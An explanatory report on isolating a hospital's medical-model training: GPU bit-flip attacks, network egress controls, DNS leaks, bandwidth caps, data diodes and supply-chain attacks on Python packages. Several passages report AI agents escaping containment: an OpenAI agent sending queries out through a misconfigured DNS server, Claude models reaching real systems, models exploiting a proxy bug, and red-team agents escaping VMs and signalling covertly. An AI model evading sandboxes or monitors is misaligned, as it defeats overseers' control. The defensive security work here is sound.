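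Until August 2026, the standard defence was error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits stored with the data that let the GPU repair any single flipped bit and detect two. ECC takes up about 6% of the memory on these cards and slows them by up to 10%, so some owners leave it off. GPUBreach found two cloud companies that left it off by default.

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) broke that defence by hammering the important rows harder than the decoy rows that distract the memory's built-in protection. The table combines their results with those from GPUHammer. All counts are with ECC off.

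| GPU | Memory type | Bit flips found |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | About 16 per gigabyte (GPUHammer), 114,000 (GPUThor) |
| RTX A5000 | GDDR6 | 378,000 per gigabyte |
| RTX A4500 | GDDR6 | 75,000 per gigabyte |
| RTX A4000 | GDDR6 | 73,000 per gigabyte |
| A10, L4, L40 | GDDR6 | None |
| A30 | HBM2 | None |
| A100 | HBM2e | None (GPUHammer only) |

With ECC off, a program on any of the four vulnerable cards could gain root on the host in about a minute, with no advance preparation. With ECC on, the researchers tested only the A6000, where the attack took four days of preparation and then under two minutes. About once an hour, it also caused an error that ECC could detect but not repair, and each error stopped every program on the GPU.

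The IOMMU still mattered. On the A6000, the researchers found 26 usable double flips. ECC detects these, but the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds afterwards, long enough for an attacker to take over the host if the IOMMU is off. The researchers also found one triple flip that ECC mistook for a single flip and "repaired" wrongly, which gave them root even with the IOMMU on. Turning on both protections therefore leaves an attacker with far fewer usable flips but does not rule out an attack.

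None of the data-centre GPUs in the table showed a flip, which is reassuring because most large training clusters use GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as the A100 does. But a card that resists today's patterns may not resist later ones. GPUThor found more than 57,000 flips in four banks of an A6000, the same model that had yielded eight about a year earlier. The tests also left out the H100 and later data-centre chips. Lin and colleagues note that server GPUs from the A100 onwards contain faults better but still rely on ECC of the same strength, so a triple flip could get past it on those GPUs too.

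NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a network that pools computing power for research, the company now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, choosing data-centre products where security matters most, reviewing who shares GPUs, and watching for memory errors and unexpected resets. Monitoring can miss an attack because the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that the GPUThor researchers planned to release their code on 15 November, which would make the attack much easier to copy.

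### Leftover data and signals between GPUs

A GPU can also leak data without any bit flips, because a program's data may stay in memory after it finishes, until something overwrites it. In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), Sorensen and Khlaaf showed that a second program could recover a language model's responses from a GPU's local memory, the small, fast working areas inside the chip. Whether this works depends on the GPU's maker, model and driver. The hospital can test its data-centre GPUs by running one job that fills local memory with a known pattern and a second that looks for it.

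Side channels reveal information indirectly, often through timing. If two programs share a cache, one can measure how often its own data gets pushed out and infer what the other is doing. Lin and colleagues list earlier side-channel attacks that recovered model parameters and other secrets. One, *Leaky DNN* (2020), used the moments when a GPU switches between programs, so it is relevant to time-slicing. Another (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used the GPU's address-translation caches to challenge MIG's isolation.

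Jobs on separate GPUs in the same server can still share some hardware. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2023) and *NVBleed* (2025) describe side channels between the GPUs of one server, and NVBleed uses NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Data-centre servers rely on NVLink, so this risk applies to them more than to a workstation with one card. For the hospital, this is probably less of a concern than a driver flaw. A timing signal may reveal a model's design or when it is training, but copying two million notes that way would be very hard unless a malicious program inside the job deliberately sent them.

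### Jobs that span several servers

Larger jobs exchange their all-reduce traffic over a dedicated network, usually InfiniBand, which was designed for supercomputers, or high-speed Ethernet. The network adapter can often read and write GPU memory directly, so the data bypasses the CPU and the host's operating-system kernel. NVIDIA calls this GPUDirect RDMA (remote direct memory access).

This saves time but bypasses the server's ordinary firewall. A Kubernetes rule that limits a container's network traffic works in the host kernel, so it doesn't affect these transfers. To read remote GPU memory, a program needs an open connection, an address and a numeric key issued by the program that made the memory available. The keys normally cross the network unencrypted, so they shouldn't be the only barrier between two teams.

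The network equipment has to separate the teams instead. On InfiniBand, a central program called the subnet manager assigns each server to numbered partitions. Every packet carries a partition number, and the receiving adapter drops packets from partitions it doesn't belong to. Switches can make the same check earlier. Ethernet networks do something similar with virtual networks (VLANs), which the switches should enforce so that someone who takes over a server can't move it to another VLAN. Whoever runs the switches can still read the traffic unless it is encrypted. Confidential computing can extend encryption to some GPU links.

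The software that manages the network is a target, since whoever controls it can redraw the partitions. In August 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* listed NVIDIA's Unified Fabric Manager, which manages InfiniBand networks, among products with new vulnerabilities. Such software belongs on a separate management network that training jobs can't reach.

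The hospital can also use the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to servers, to reserve certain servers for one team and prevent others from submitting jobs to them. Kubernetes and Slurm, a scheduler common in research computing, both support this. The hospital should also check that a job can open only the GPUs assigned to it, because in the NVIDIA toolkit's older mode, an image could use an environment variable to request every GPU on the server, regardless of what the scheduler had assigned. Administrators can make the toolkit ignore that variable in unprivileged containers.

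When a job ends, the scheduler should run a clean-up script before it releases the GPUs. The script stops any remaining processes, overwrites GPU memory and resets each GPU, which should also clear the on-chip memory that an overwrite can miss. Overwriting 80 gigabytes takes 0.04 seconds at 2 terabytes per second, roughly the memory speed of an A100.

Resetting a GPU doesn't undo every change made to it. In its ECC tests, GPUThor used a downloadable tool to rewrite a small permanent store on the A6000 so that the card wouldn't retire its faulty memory rows. A team with root in a VM and a whole GPU might be able to do the same. The clean-up script should therefore compare the GPU's firmware version and stored error records with those from before the job. If they differ unexpectedly, the server should stay out of use until someone has looked at it.

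### A worked choice: two teams and eight GPUs

The hospital's language-model team has to share a server with an imaging team. The server has eight 80-gigabyte A100s. Both teams run code from outside packages, and neither is allowed to see the other's patient records.

The language-model job needs more than one GPU. A checkpoint with the optimiser's state takes roughly 100 gigabytes, and the proposed weight changes add another 16. Spread across four GPUs, that is 29 gigabytes each, leaving 51 for intermediate results. MIG doesn't suit this job because a partition is never larger than one GPU. Time-slicing would let both teams use all eight GPUs, but it puts their data in the same GPU memory under the same driver.

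The simplest remaining option is to give each of the two teams a container with four GPUs. The teams would no longer share GPU memory, but they would still share the host kernel, the NVIDIA driver and the toolkit. A flaw in any of these could let a malicious package in one team's job read the other team's records.

Two VMs, each with four passed-through GPUs, are a better choice. Each VM has its own kernel, driver and toolkit, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in any of these would also have to break the hypervisor or the IOMMU's protection to reach the other team. The hospital needs a full hypervisor for this, since Firecracker lacks GPU support.

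The IOMMU and ECC must also be on, and each VM should have its own network adapters in its own network partition. Servers like this one often connect all eight GPUs through shared NVLink switches, which NVIDIA's Fabric Manager can divide so that each group of four GPUs communicates only within itself. Each team should still run its job in a restricted container inside its VM.

The main drawback is reduced flexibility. If the language-model team trains for three days every two weeks, its four GPUs sit idle for the other eleven days unless an administrator wipes them and reassigns them to the other VM.

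The teams could also take turns using the whole server. If training speed doubled with eight GPUs, a three-day job would finish in a day and a half, and a 20-minute wipe and restart would add about 1% to that time. The two jobs would never run at once, so neither could be used to monitor the other through NVLink. Taking turns is safer, but the two VMs suit teams that need GPUs every day.

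## Blocking network traffic in and out

Separate VMs and GPUs keep the two teams' data apart, but a malicious package inside either VM can still open a connection and send the notes to the package's author. Cloud services usually allow such connections until the customer changes the settings. By default, clusters on Microsoft's Azure Kubernetes Service have unrestricted outbound access, and containers on Amazon's SageMaker training service have internet access.

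### Building the network in steps

The hospital can start by giving its training servers no public internet addresses, so that nobody outside can connect to them directly. Staff connect through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection for authenticated users, as researchers at OpenAI did in 2024. This restricts only inbound traffic, because a server with a private address can usually still reach the internet through a gateway that has a public one.

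The next step is to make the control plane private. The control plane is the part of Kubernetes that takes instructions, and it includes the API server that applies the admission rules. On an ordinary Azure cluster it has a public address, so someone with an administrator's stolen credentials could log in from anywhere and delete the network rules. If its only address is inside the hospital's network, an attacker with those credentials also has to get into that network.

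Then the hospital either removes the outbound gateway or puts a firewall on separate equipment in front of it to block every connection not on the allowlist. Writing the allowlist can be difficult. Microsoft's list of required destinations for an ordinary Azure cluster has nine domain names, two of them with wildcards. GPU servers need three more for drivers and related software, and monitoring tools add others. The numeric addresses behind these names change, so a filter that matches only addresses can't enforce the list. The firewall has to read the domain name at the start of each connection, and a malicious program can send a false one.

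Wildcards are a particular problem when a cloud provider puts all its customers' addresses under the same domain. A rule that allows every storage address at the provider also allows any storage account an attacker opens there. Microsoft notes that customers of one of its monitoring services can replace the wildcard with the exact addresses of their own resources.

Private links shorten the list. On Azure, a private link gives one resource, such as the storage account that holds the notes, an address inside the customer's network. OpenAI connected the storage for its research model weights this way and still required users to authenticate. The hospital should also turn off the storage account's public address, or someone with a stolen key could bypass the private network.

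### Name lookups

Programs usually refer to other computers by name, and a Domain Name System (DNS) server translates each name into a numeric address. If the server has no address stored for a name, it queries other servers on the internet, eventually including one run by the domain's owner. The owner sees the requested name and chooses the reply. A job that can't connect to anything outside can therefore still exchange small amounts of data with an outsider through these names and replies, if its DNS server sends queries to outside servers.

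On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent working on an information-search task without permission to use the internet found that it could reach a DNS server and sent questions through it to a public chatbot, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the server was misconfigured and that OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days.

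The hospital's DNS server should resolve only a fixed set of internal names and forward no queries. The hospital should test this restriction separately from its firewall, because on a rented network the cloud provider often supplies the DNS server, and the customer's firewall rules may not cover it.

### Logging and testing

The firewall and DNS server should log both allowed and refused attempts, and send the logs somewhere the job can't edit them. A training job contacts the same few machines for days, so even one refused connection is worth investigating. An agent exploring a new task causes many more refused connections, most of them harmless, which makes its logs harder to interpret.

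Internet access can also be left on when it is meant to be blocked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The tests ran on another organisation's systems. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but someone had left it on by mistake. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and it now asks its outside testers to check that configuration before every evaluation.

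The hospital can automate such a check. Before any notes are loaded, a short program inside the container tries to connect to an outside server and to look up an outside domain name. If either attempt succeeds, the job doesn't start.

### A Kubernetes network policy and what it misses

Kubernetes has its own network rules, which can add a layer of protection inside the firewall. The policy below covers every container in the `training` section of the hospital's cluster. It lets them communicate with each other and with one storage address, and blocks all other traffic in both directions.

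```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: training-only
  namespace: training
spec:
  podSelector: {}            # every pod in this section
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
  ingress:
    - from:
        - podSelector: {}    # other pods in this section
  egress:
    - to:
        - podSelector: {}
    - to:
        - ipBlock:
            cidr: 10.20.0.5/32   # private link to storage
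      ports:
        - protocol: TCP
          port: 443
```

A pod is a group of one or more containers that Kubernetes starts together, and "ingress" means inbound traffic. The policy has no rule allowing DNS, so DNS lookups fail too. Administrators can instead write the storage account's name and address into a file in the container.

The policy filters traffic only by address, port and pod label, so it treats a checkpoint and a file full of patient notes the same way when the job sends both to the same address over the same encrypted connection. It also doesn't cover downloads that the server makes for itself, such as container images, or direct transfers between GPUs that bypass the host's operating-system kernel. It usually doesn't apply to containers that use the host's own network either, although the "restricted" label already forbids those.

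Kubernetes accepts a network policy even if the cluster's networking software can't enforce it, and gives no warning. Policies only add permissions, so if a researcher creates a second one that allows all outbound traffic, the first can't block that traffic. Only administrators should therefore be able to create policies. The standard policy format also has no option for logging refused connections, so the hospital needs other software for that.

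### SageMaker's internet-free mode

SageMaker, the training service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), can get data to a training job that has no network connection by moving the files itself. AWS's *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode* (2026), draft documentation for its European Sovereign Cloud, describes how this works.

The hospital would put its notes in S3, Amazon's storage service, and set `EnableNetworkIsolation` to `True` when it creates the job. SageMaker then copies the notes to the training server. This copying happens outside the container and uses an "execution role", a set of permissions the hospital has granted to SageMaker. The container reads the notes as local files, trains the model and writes the result to local files. SageMaker uploads the result to S3, again from outside the container.

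The container can't make outbound network calls while it runs, not even to S3. It also receives no AWS credentials, so a malicious package can't use the hospital's identity to call other AWS services. If the job spans several servers, its containers can communicate with each other, which all-reduce requires, but with nothing else.

The hospital could instead leave this mode off and restrict the job with a virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network within AWS that it configures. AWS warns that this takes more work and that customers can get it wrong. If the hospital uses both, SageMaker's transfers to and from S3 pass through the hospital's VPC, where it can log and restrict them, but the container still can't reach anything in the VPC.

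AWS requires the internet-free mode for software from its Marketplace, where customers run other companies' code on their own data. Two of AWS's ready-made containers can't use the mode because they need direct access to S3. One is for Chainer, an older framework for training neural networks, and the other is for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The hospital's fine-tuning job needs neither container. A team that wanted reinforcement learning would have to build a container that works from local files or rely on VPC rules.

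The mode blocks the container's own network access, but SageMaker still uploads whatever the container leaves in its output folder. A malicious package could hide notes among the model files there. SageMaker would upload them to the hospital's own storage, so the thief would still need someone to release them, and a human review of outputs gives the hospital a chance to catch them. The hospital should also limit the execution role to one storage location for input and one for output.

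### Azure's private and "air-gapped" clusters

Azure leaves more of the design to the customer. *AI Inferencing in Air-Gapped Environments* (damocelj, 2026), a post by a Microsoft employee, compares three kinds of Kubernetes cluster. Its example runs a finished model instead of training one, but the network is the same.

| | Public cluster | Private cluster with a firewall | Network-isolated cluster |
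|---|---|---|---|
| Control plane | Public address | Private address | Private address |
| Outbound traffic | Unrestricted by default | Only what the firewall allows | No route by default, or actively blocked |
| Source of container images | Public registries | Public registries through the firewall, or a private registry | A private registry, which can fetch missing images from outside |
| Likely mistake | Leaving the defaults in place | An allowlist entry that is too broad | Adding a route or a public address later |

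damocelj calls the private cluster "fail-open", because a mistake in the firewall rules can let data out. The term is a little unfair. A firewall that refuses everything by default blocks traffic when someone forgets a rule, and lets data out only when someone writes a rule too broadly. But with a dozen or more destinations on the list, broad rules are likely.

The network-isolated cluster needs no such list to start up. Microsoft offers two settings for it, `none` and `block`. With `none`, Azure sets up no outbound route, but the customer can add one, and a server with a public address can still send traffic out. With `block`, Azure adds rules that block all outbound traffic. This is safer, but Microsoft still lists `block` as a preview feature and advises against using previews in production. Customers who manage their own virtual network can get a similar effect by adding their own blocking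 rules.

damocelj describes this cluster as air-gapped, which usually means that a system has no network connection to the outside at all. This cluster has an indirect one. Its servers get container images from a private registry, and if an image is missing, the registry fetches it from Microsoft's public registry. Customers can also set the private registry to fetch from other public sources, such as Docker Hub. Anyone who can ask the registry for an image can then trigger a request on the internet. That is a far narrower route than an open connection, and the hospital can narrow it further by listing the exact images that the registry may fetch.

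A typical container image for running a language model doesn't include the model's weights. The software downloads them when it starts, which fails in an isolated cluster. The customer can instead build an image that includes the weights, or use a jump box, a machine connected to both the internet and the isolated network, to download them to a file share that the cluster can read.

The hospital would need one of these methods for the public model it plans to fine-tune. Building the image is safer, because a jump box can reach both the internet and the hospital's private storage, which makes it a good target for attackers. If the hospital uses a jump box, the training job should be able to read the file share but not write to it. Otherwise a malicious package could leave data there for an attacker who controls the jump box. The hospital can also delete the jump box once the download finishes,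 since the public model doesn't change.

Servers in these clusters can't download individual security fixes from the internet, so administrators replace the whole server image with one that includes the latest fixes. They also have to install NVIDIA's drivers offline, which damocelj describes as complex and slow. Microsoft has previewed a service that installs and maintains the drivers, but customers who use it can't control the driver version. That could cause problems for anyone using gVisor, which works only with certain versions.

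### Why every allowed service widens the boundary

Each service that a job can contact accepts input from it, and many of these services can reach places the job can't. An attacker inside the job can look for a bug in a service or a way to use it that its administrators didn't intend. The job's real boundary therefore includes everything those services can connect to.

Both kinds of attack worked at OpenAI in 2026. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes flaws in shared infrastructure, including a bug in a package proxy that OpenAI's models exploited in July. In September, an agent succeeded without exploiting a bug, because a DNS server answered its queries.

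On 18 August, between the two incidents, OpenAI set out the principle that compromising one job or supporting service in its research systems must not be enough to give an attacker access to the internet or other internal networks. The company said it had begun removing shared services that might be vulnerable and reducing permanent access rights. Anthropic reported that month that it had retired some shared services, set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity.

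The hospital can apply the principle by checking where an attacker could connect from each service on its allowlist. For example, if the job sends its logs to a collector that can reach only one internal storage account, an attacker who takes over the collector still can't reach the internet. If the collector also forwards logs to an outside monitoring company, the hospital should put a second, separately managed firewall between it and the internet. A package proxy has the same problem, because it fetches packages from the internet.

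The principle is hard to carry out. The September agent got online through a single misconfigured service, about a month after OpenAI published the rule. Exceptions also build up over time. In 2024 OpenAI described some as vital for research, provided that other controls compensated for them. If each allowlist entry had an expiry date, someone would at least have to justify renewing it.

On 23 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had cut live internet access from all training of its most advanced models. Constantin reports that the models now search and browse a stored copy of the web. OpenAI can't isolate the systems completely yet, because some tests need outside connections, both to run and for staff to monitor them. On 9 October, Anthropic had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

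OpenAI also had teams of its strongest models attack the new boundaries, using hundreds of billions of tokens. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* groups their findings into escapes from hardened VMs, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. Some agents chained several bugs to escape small VMs. Others sent signals between separate machines through the timing of shared hardware, which no firewall rule covers. OpenAI sent fixes to the developers of gVisor, Kata Containers, Docker's underlying software and the Linux kernel, and added monitoring for the hidden signals.

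OpenAI said the agents found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, and that it expects future models to find new flaws. The discoveries give the hospital another reason to keep agents off the main training servers. The stored copy of the web is also a useful example for the hospital, because an agent that needs medical reference works while cleaning the notes can search an internal copy without anyone outside seeing its searches.

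### Limiting how much data can leave

Some outbound traffic usually remains, and the hospital can limit its volume. In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. Weights are very large files, so a thief has to send an unusual amount of data or take a long time, and either gives the company a chance to notice and block the transfer. Anthropic expects eventually to set limits so low that stealing the weights unnoticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had compromised much of its network. It hasn't published the rates.

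The time to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A 2-terabyte checkpoint is 16 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits per second, a common speed for a server's network connection, copying it takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. At 1 megabit per second, it takes 16 million seconds, or 185 days.

| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 10 Gbit/s | Time at 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
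| Checkpoint of a large model | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 185 days |
| The hospital's checkpoint, with the optimiser's state | 100 GB | 80 seconds | 9 days |
| The hospital's model weights | 16 GB | 13 seconds | 36 hours |
| All two million notes | 6 GB | 5 seconds | 13 hours |
| About 330 patient notes | 1 MB | Under a millisecond | 8 seconds |

Rate limits therefore protect large model weights but not small secrets. A limit that would delay the theft of the large model by half a year would still let hundreds of patient notes out within seconds.

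The 185-day estimate is also optimistic. The hospital's checkpoint takes up about 12.5 bytes per weight, so a 2-terabyte checkpoint at that ratio would hold a model with about 160 billion weights. A thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need the optimiser's state. They could also round each weight to 4 bits, as people often do to fit models onto smaller machines, which makes the model somewhat worse. That leaves 80 gigabytes, which would take about a week to send at 1 megabit per second.

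A daily cap on outbound data is stricter than a limit on speed. At 1 megabit per second, nearly 11 gigabytes can leave in a day. If the hospital's cluster normally sends out only a few megabytes of status reports a day, it could work under a daily cap of 50 megabytes, and stealing the model's weights would then take 320 days. But a thief could still take about 17,000 notes on the first day, and more by compressing them. The cap has to apply to all connections combined, or an attacker could get around it by opening a hundred at once.

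Such limits belong at the outer edge of the network, because checkpoints have to reach internal storage at full speed. At 1 megabit per second, the hospital would wait nine days for each one. If the finished model has to leave the network, that transfer will need a planned exception. Anthropic found that setting limits had the side benefit of forcing it to learn what was leaving its systems and why. The hospital would have to learn the same about its own systems before choosing a sensible cap.

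### One-way links and air gaps

A firewall is software, which can have bugs or bad settings. A one-way link, also known as a data diode, uses hardware to enforce the direction of traffic. A typical one is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so no software flaw can send data back along the fibre.

The direction of a one-way link depends on what the owner wants to protect. A power station may point the link outwards, so that engineers elsewhere can read its instruments but nobody can send it commands. An organisation with secrets points it inwards. In the hospital's case, new notes, software and security updates can enter the training network, but the notes can't leave by the same route. An outward link for logs would be a leak, even though no attacker could send instructions back through it.

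Ordinary network protocols don't work over a one-way link because they need the receiver to confirm each piece of data and request any that is missing. The sender has to add extra data that lets the receiver repair errors, or send everything twice. At 1 gigabit per second, the 16-gigabyte public model takes just over two minutes to send once and just over four to send twice. A computer inside then checks the file's digital signature, which shows who issued the file and whether it has changed. If the check fails, someone inside has to notice and ask the sender to try again, by telephone if necessary.

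A full air gap removes even that link. A staff member downloads an update on an outside machine, checks its signature, scans it for malware and copies it to a disk. They carry the disk to the isolated network and check the files again there before installing them. The carrier and the disk now connect the two networks, so malware can still get in. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, probably reached its target on USB drives. A disk that goes back outside can also carry stolen notes, so the hospital should either destroy each disk after one inward trip or use write-once discs.

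An air gap is only slightly better at keeping data in than an inward one-way link, because the notes have no network route out in either case. The one-way link makes frequent updates much easier. If staff carry updates in on disk once a month, a flaw that the developers fixed the day after a visit stays open for about a month. With a one-way link, the fix can arrive within minutes, though someone still has to test and install it. An air gap suits a network that rarely changes and takes in so few files that people can inspect each one.

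Both designs stop a malicious package from sending notes to its author, but they don't stop it from damaging the model or hiding notes in a file that the hospital later approves for release. They generally require the hospital to own its equipment or rent dedicated equipment in a building where it can control the cabling. On an ordinary public cloud, the closest equivalents are a network-isolated cluster and SageMaker's internet-free mode, both of which depend on the provider's software for separation.

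## Installing software without an internet connection

One-way links and hand-carried disks can bring software into the training network, but the hospital still has to decide which software to trust. Its training job needs a few hundred packages. The researchers chose some of them, such as PyTorch, the framework that does the training arithmetic, but most of the others are included only because another package needs them.

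### What an ordinary install can run

On a server with internet access, a researcher can install a Python package by typing `pip install` and the package's name. Pip, Python's standard installer, downloads the newest version from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry where anyone can publish. It also downloads the other packages that this one needs, called its dependencies, and then their dependencies, so a request for one package may install fifty.

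By default, pip runs arbitrary code from the packages it installs and doesn't check for remote tampering, according to pip's *Secure installs*. A package in source form has a build script, which pip runs during installation. The option `--only-binary :all:` makes pip accept only wheels, which are packages in binary form and have no build script. A wheel's code still runs with the job's permissions as soon as the training program imports it, and sometimes it can run even earlier. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models. The blog 4o4-ai, citing Mozilla AI, describes malware that ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM.

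Inside the locked-down cluster, the firewall makes it hard for such code to send the notes out. But somebody has to download the packages on a machine with internet access, and malware can run there too.

### Attacks on machine-learning packages

In December 2022, the daily test version of PyTorch depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own index. In an early attack on AI developers, someone published a malicious package with the same name on PyPI, and pip installed that one instead. PyTorch warned everyone who had used pip to install the test version on Linux between 25 and 30 December. The malicious package ran when a program imported it. It collected login keys and up to 1,000 small files from the user's home directory, then sent them out in encrypted DNS queries. A firewall that allowed DNS traffic to any server would have let those queries through. PyTorch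 renamed its dependency and put a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat.

The 2026 attacks mostly took over packages that people already used. The attackers who published malicious versions of LiteLLM had got a publishing key through Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran automatically. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted more than 119,000 downloads before administrators blocked the package. The report estimated that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM's usual installs fetched the latest version every time. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) relays a count of 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which had no version limit that would have excluded the malicious versions.

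Three more attacks followed in April. Gurucul's *Xinference PyPI Supply Chain Attack* lists three malicious versions of Xinference, a package for running models. Ars Technica's *Open source package with 1 million monthly downloads stole user credentials* (2026) describes a similar attack on element-data, a package for monitoring machine-learning systems. The third attack, on PyTorch Lightning, is closest to the hospital's case because that package runs the training loop. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 contained code that appeared to steal credentials. The maintainers told users to replace every credential the code might have reached and to rebuild affected systems from a clean state.

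On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes (InfoQ, *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages*, 2026). TanStack makes JavaScript libraries for websites, which training jobs don't need. But Security Boulevard (2026) reports that by the end of the day the same group had compromised over 170 packages on PyPI and the JavaScript registry npm, including some from the AI companies Mistral AI and Guardrails AI.

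The TanStack malware ran during an ordinary install, and two companies have described how it affected them. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the malware reached two employees' devices and stole a limited number of credentials from the code repositories those employees could open. The repositories also held the certificates that prove an OpenAI app is genuine. OpenAI found no misuse of the certificates but replaced them, so all its Mac users had to update their apps.

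Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, fared worse. The malware ran on its build machines on 11 May and stole credentials. The company replaced them but missed one. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says that an attacker used this credential to copy all of the company's repositories, then demanded a ransom, which the company refused to pay. Grafana froze non-critical code changes for eight days and scanned 1,200 repositories for tampering. Neither company found any sign that the attackers had reached customers' data in its production systems.

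Both thefts began on connected machines that developers used for everyday work. The hospital's download machine should therefore hold no patient notes and no credentials for the training network, and staff should wipe it after each batch of packages.

### From a request to a running job

In a controlled pipeline, the researcher first submits a request that names the package and explains what it is for. A reviewer then checks the spelling and whether an approved package already does the same thing. Spelling matters because PyPI gains 700 to 800 new projects a day, and most malware there arrives as a new package, often with a name close to a popular one.

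A tool then works out the full list of dependencies and pins each one, which means fixing its exact version. It also records a hash of each file, a short string calculated from the file's contents. This requirements file has two made-up packages:

```text
note-tools==1.2 \
    --hash=sha256:2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824
text-batcher==3.0.1 \
    --hash=sha256:486ea46224d1bb4fb680f34f7c9ad96a8f24ec88be73ea8e5a6c65260e9cb8a7
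```

The hashes are the examples in pip's documentation, and they happen to be those of the words "hello" and "world". Suppose the approved note-tools file contained only "hello" and someone changed it to "Hello". The new hash has nothing visibly in common with the old one, so pip stops before installing anything:

```text
ERROR: THESE PACKAGES DO NOT MATCH THE HASHES FROM THE REQUIREMENTS FILE.
    note-tools==1.2:
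        Expected sha256 2cf24dba5fb0a30e...
             Got        185f8db32271fe25...
```

An incomplete download can also cause this error. In *Hash Issue*, a forum post, a user got the error while downloading a 2.6-gigabyte PyTorch file. The progress bar had stopped at 2.2 gigabytes, so a broken connection is a more likely explanation than an attack. The hospital should download the file again and, if the hash is still wrong, investigate.

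The option `--require-hashes` makes pip reject any package without a hash, including dependencies that nobody listed. Without it, one unlisted dependency could let in unreviewed code. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a January 2026 demonstration in which the security company SafeDep used this gap with a harmless script that had one unpinned dependency. The dependency could be harmless or missing when someone reviewed the script. An attacker could later publish a malicious version, which the script would install on its next run.

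Pinning only the version also used to leave a gap, because the owner of a PyPI project could add new files to an old version. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) describes a July 2026 rule that closes most of this gap by blocking new files on releases older than 14 days. PyPI knew of no attack that had used the gap. Pinning the hash closes it completely, since a new file has a different hash.

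But a hash can't show whether the original file was safe. As the Python Developer Tooling Handbook points out, if an attacker publishes a malicious version through the normal channel, the recorded hash is the hash of the malicious file. So the next step is scanning. One kind of scanner compares the list with databases of known flaws and malware, and another looks for suspicious code, such as an installation script that opens a network connection. Databases can lag behind public warnings. PyTorch Lightning's maintainers published their warning on 30 April, but the OSV record dates from 29 June, so a scanner relying only on that record would have missed the malware for two months.

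The hospital can build some packages itself from their public source code. This helps when an attacker has changed the published package but not the source. Mozilla AI found LiteLLM's public source clean, and according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package* (2026), the malicious version 2.4.6 of Mistral AI's package matched no release in its source repository. Building from either repository would have avoided the malware. However, building PyTorch from source can take hours, and any malicious code already in the source will be included in the build. Building from source makes most sense for small packages with few maintainers.

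Staff then install the approved files into a container image. A separate machine, which holds the hospital's private signing key, signs the image's hash once a reviewer approves. Malware on the download machine can't sign anything because the key isn't stored there. Some signing tools record every signature in a public online log by default, so the hospital has to configure its tool to work offline.

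The image and its signature then enter the training network by one-way link or disk. When a researcher submits a job, an admission rule in Kubernetes checks the signature against the hospital's public key and rejects the job if the check fails. Kubernetes needs an add-on for this, such as Kyverno, and administrators should configure Kubernetes to refuse jobs if the add-on stops working. Jobs should also specify images by hash, because someone with write access to the registry can point a label such as `latest` at a different image.

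The signature shows that the image came through the hospital's pipeline and hasn't changed since, but the contents could still be harmful. Some of the malicious packages in the TanStack campaign had valid signed certificates of origin, because the attacker had hijacked the project's real build system.

### Waiting before using a new release

Most malicious versions don't stay available for long, so the hospital can avoid many of them by refusing any release that is only a few days old, a practice developers call a cooldown. The table compares two waiting periods with attacks whose duration is known. The same attackers compromised LiteLLM and Telnyx, a communications library. The time for Guardrails AI's package comes from CraftedSignal (2026), and TanStack's detection time comes from Linsley's *Postmortem*. XZ Utils is a compression tool found on most Linux systems.

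| Attack | Date | How long the malicious version lasted | Three-day wait | Seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton | December 2022 | About 5 days | Too short | Long enough |
| XZ Utils | February to March 2024 | About 5 weeks | Too short | Too short |
| LiteLLM | March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Long enough | Long enough |
| Telnyx | March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Long enough | Long enough |
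| guardrails-ai | 11 May 2026 | About 2 hours until researchers identified it | Long enough | Long enough |
| TanStack | 11 May 2026 | 20 minutes until detection, then some hours until removal | Long enough | Long enough |

Even a one-day wait would have protected against the four attacks from 2026. The malicious TanStack versions took longer to remove than to detect because npm doesn't allow immediate removal of a version that other packages depend on, according to the site devtake. OpenAI had already begun to introduce a waiting period when the TanStack attack came, but the two affected devices didn't have it yet. OpenAI says the setting would have prevented the download.

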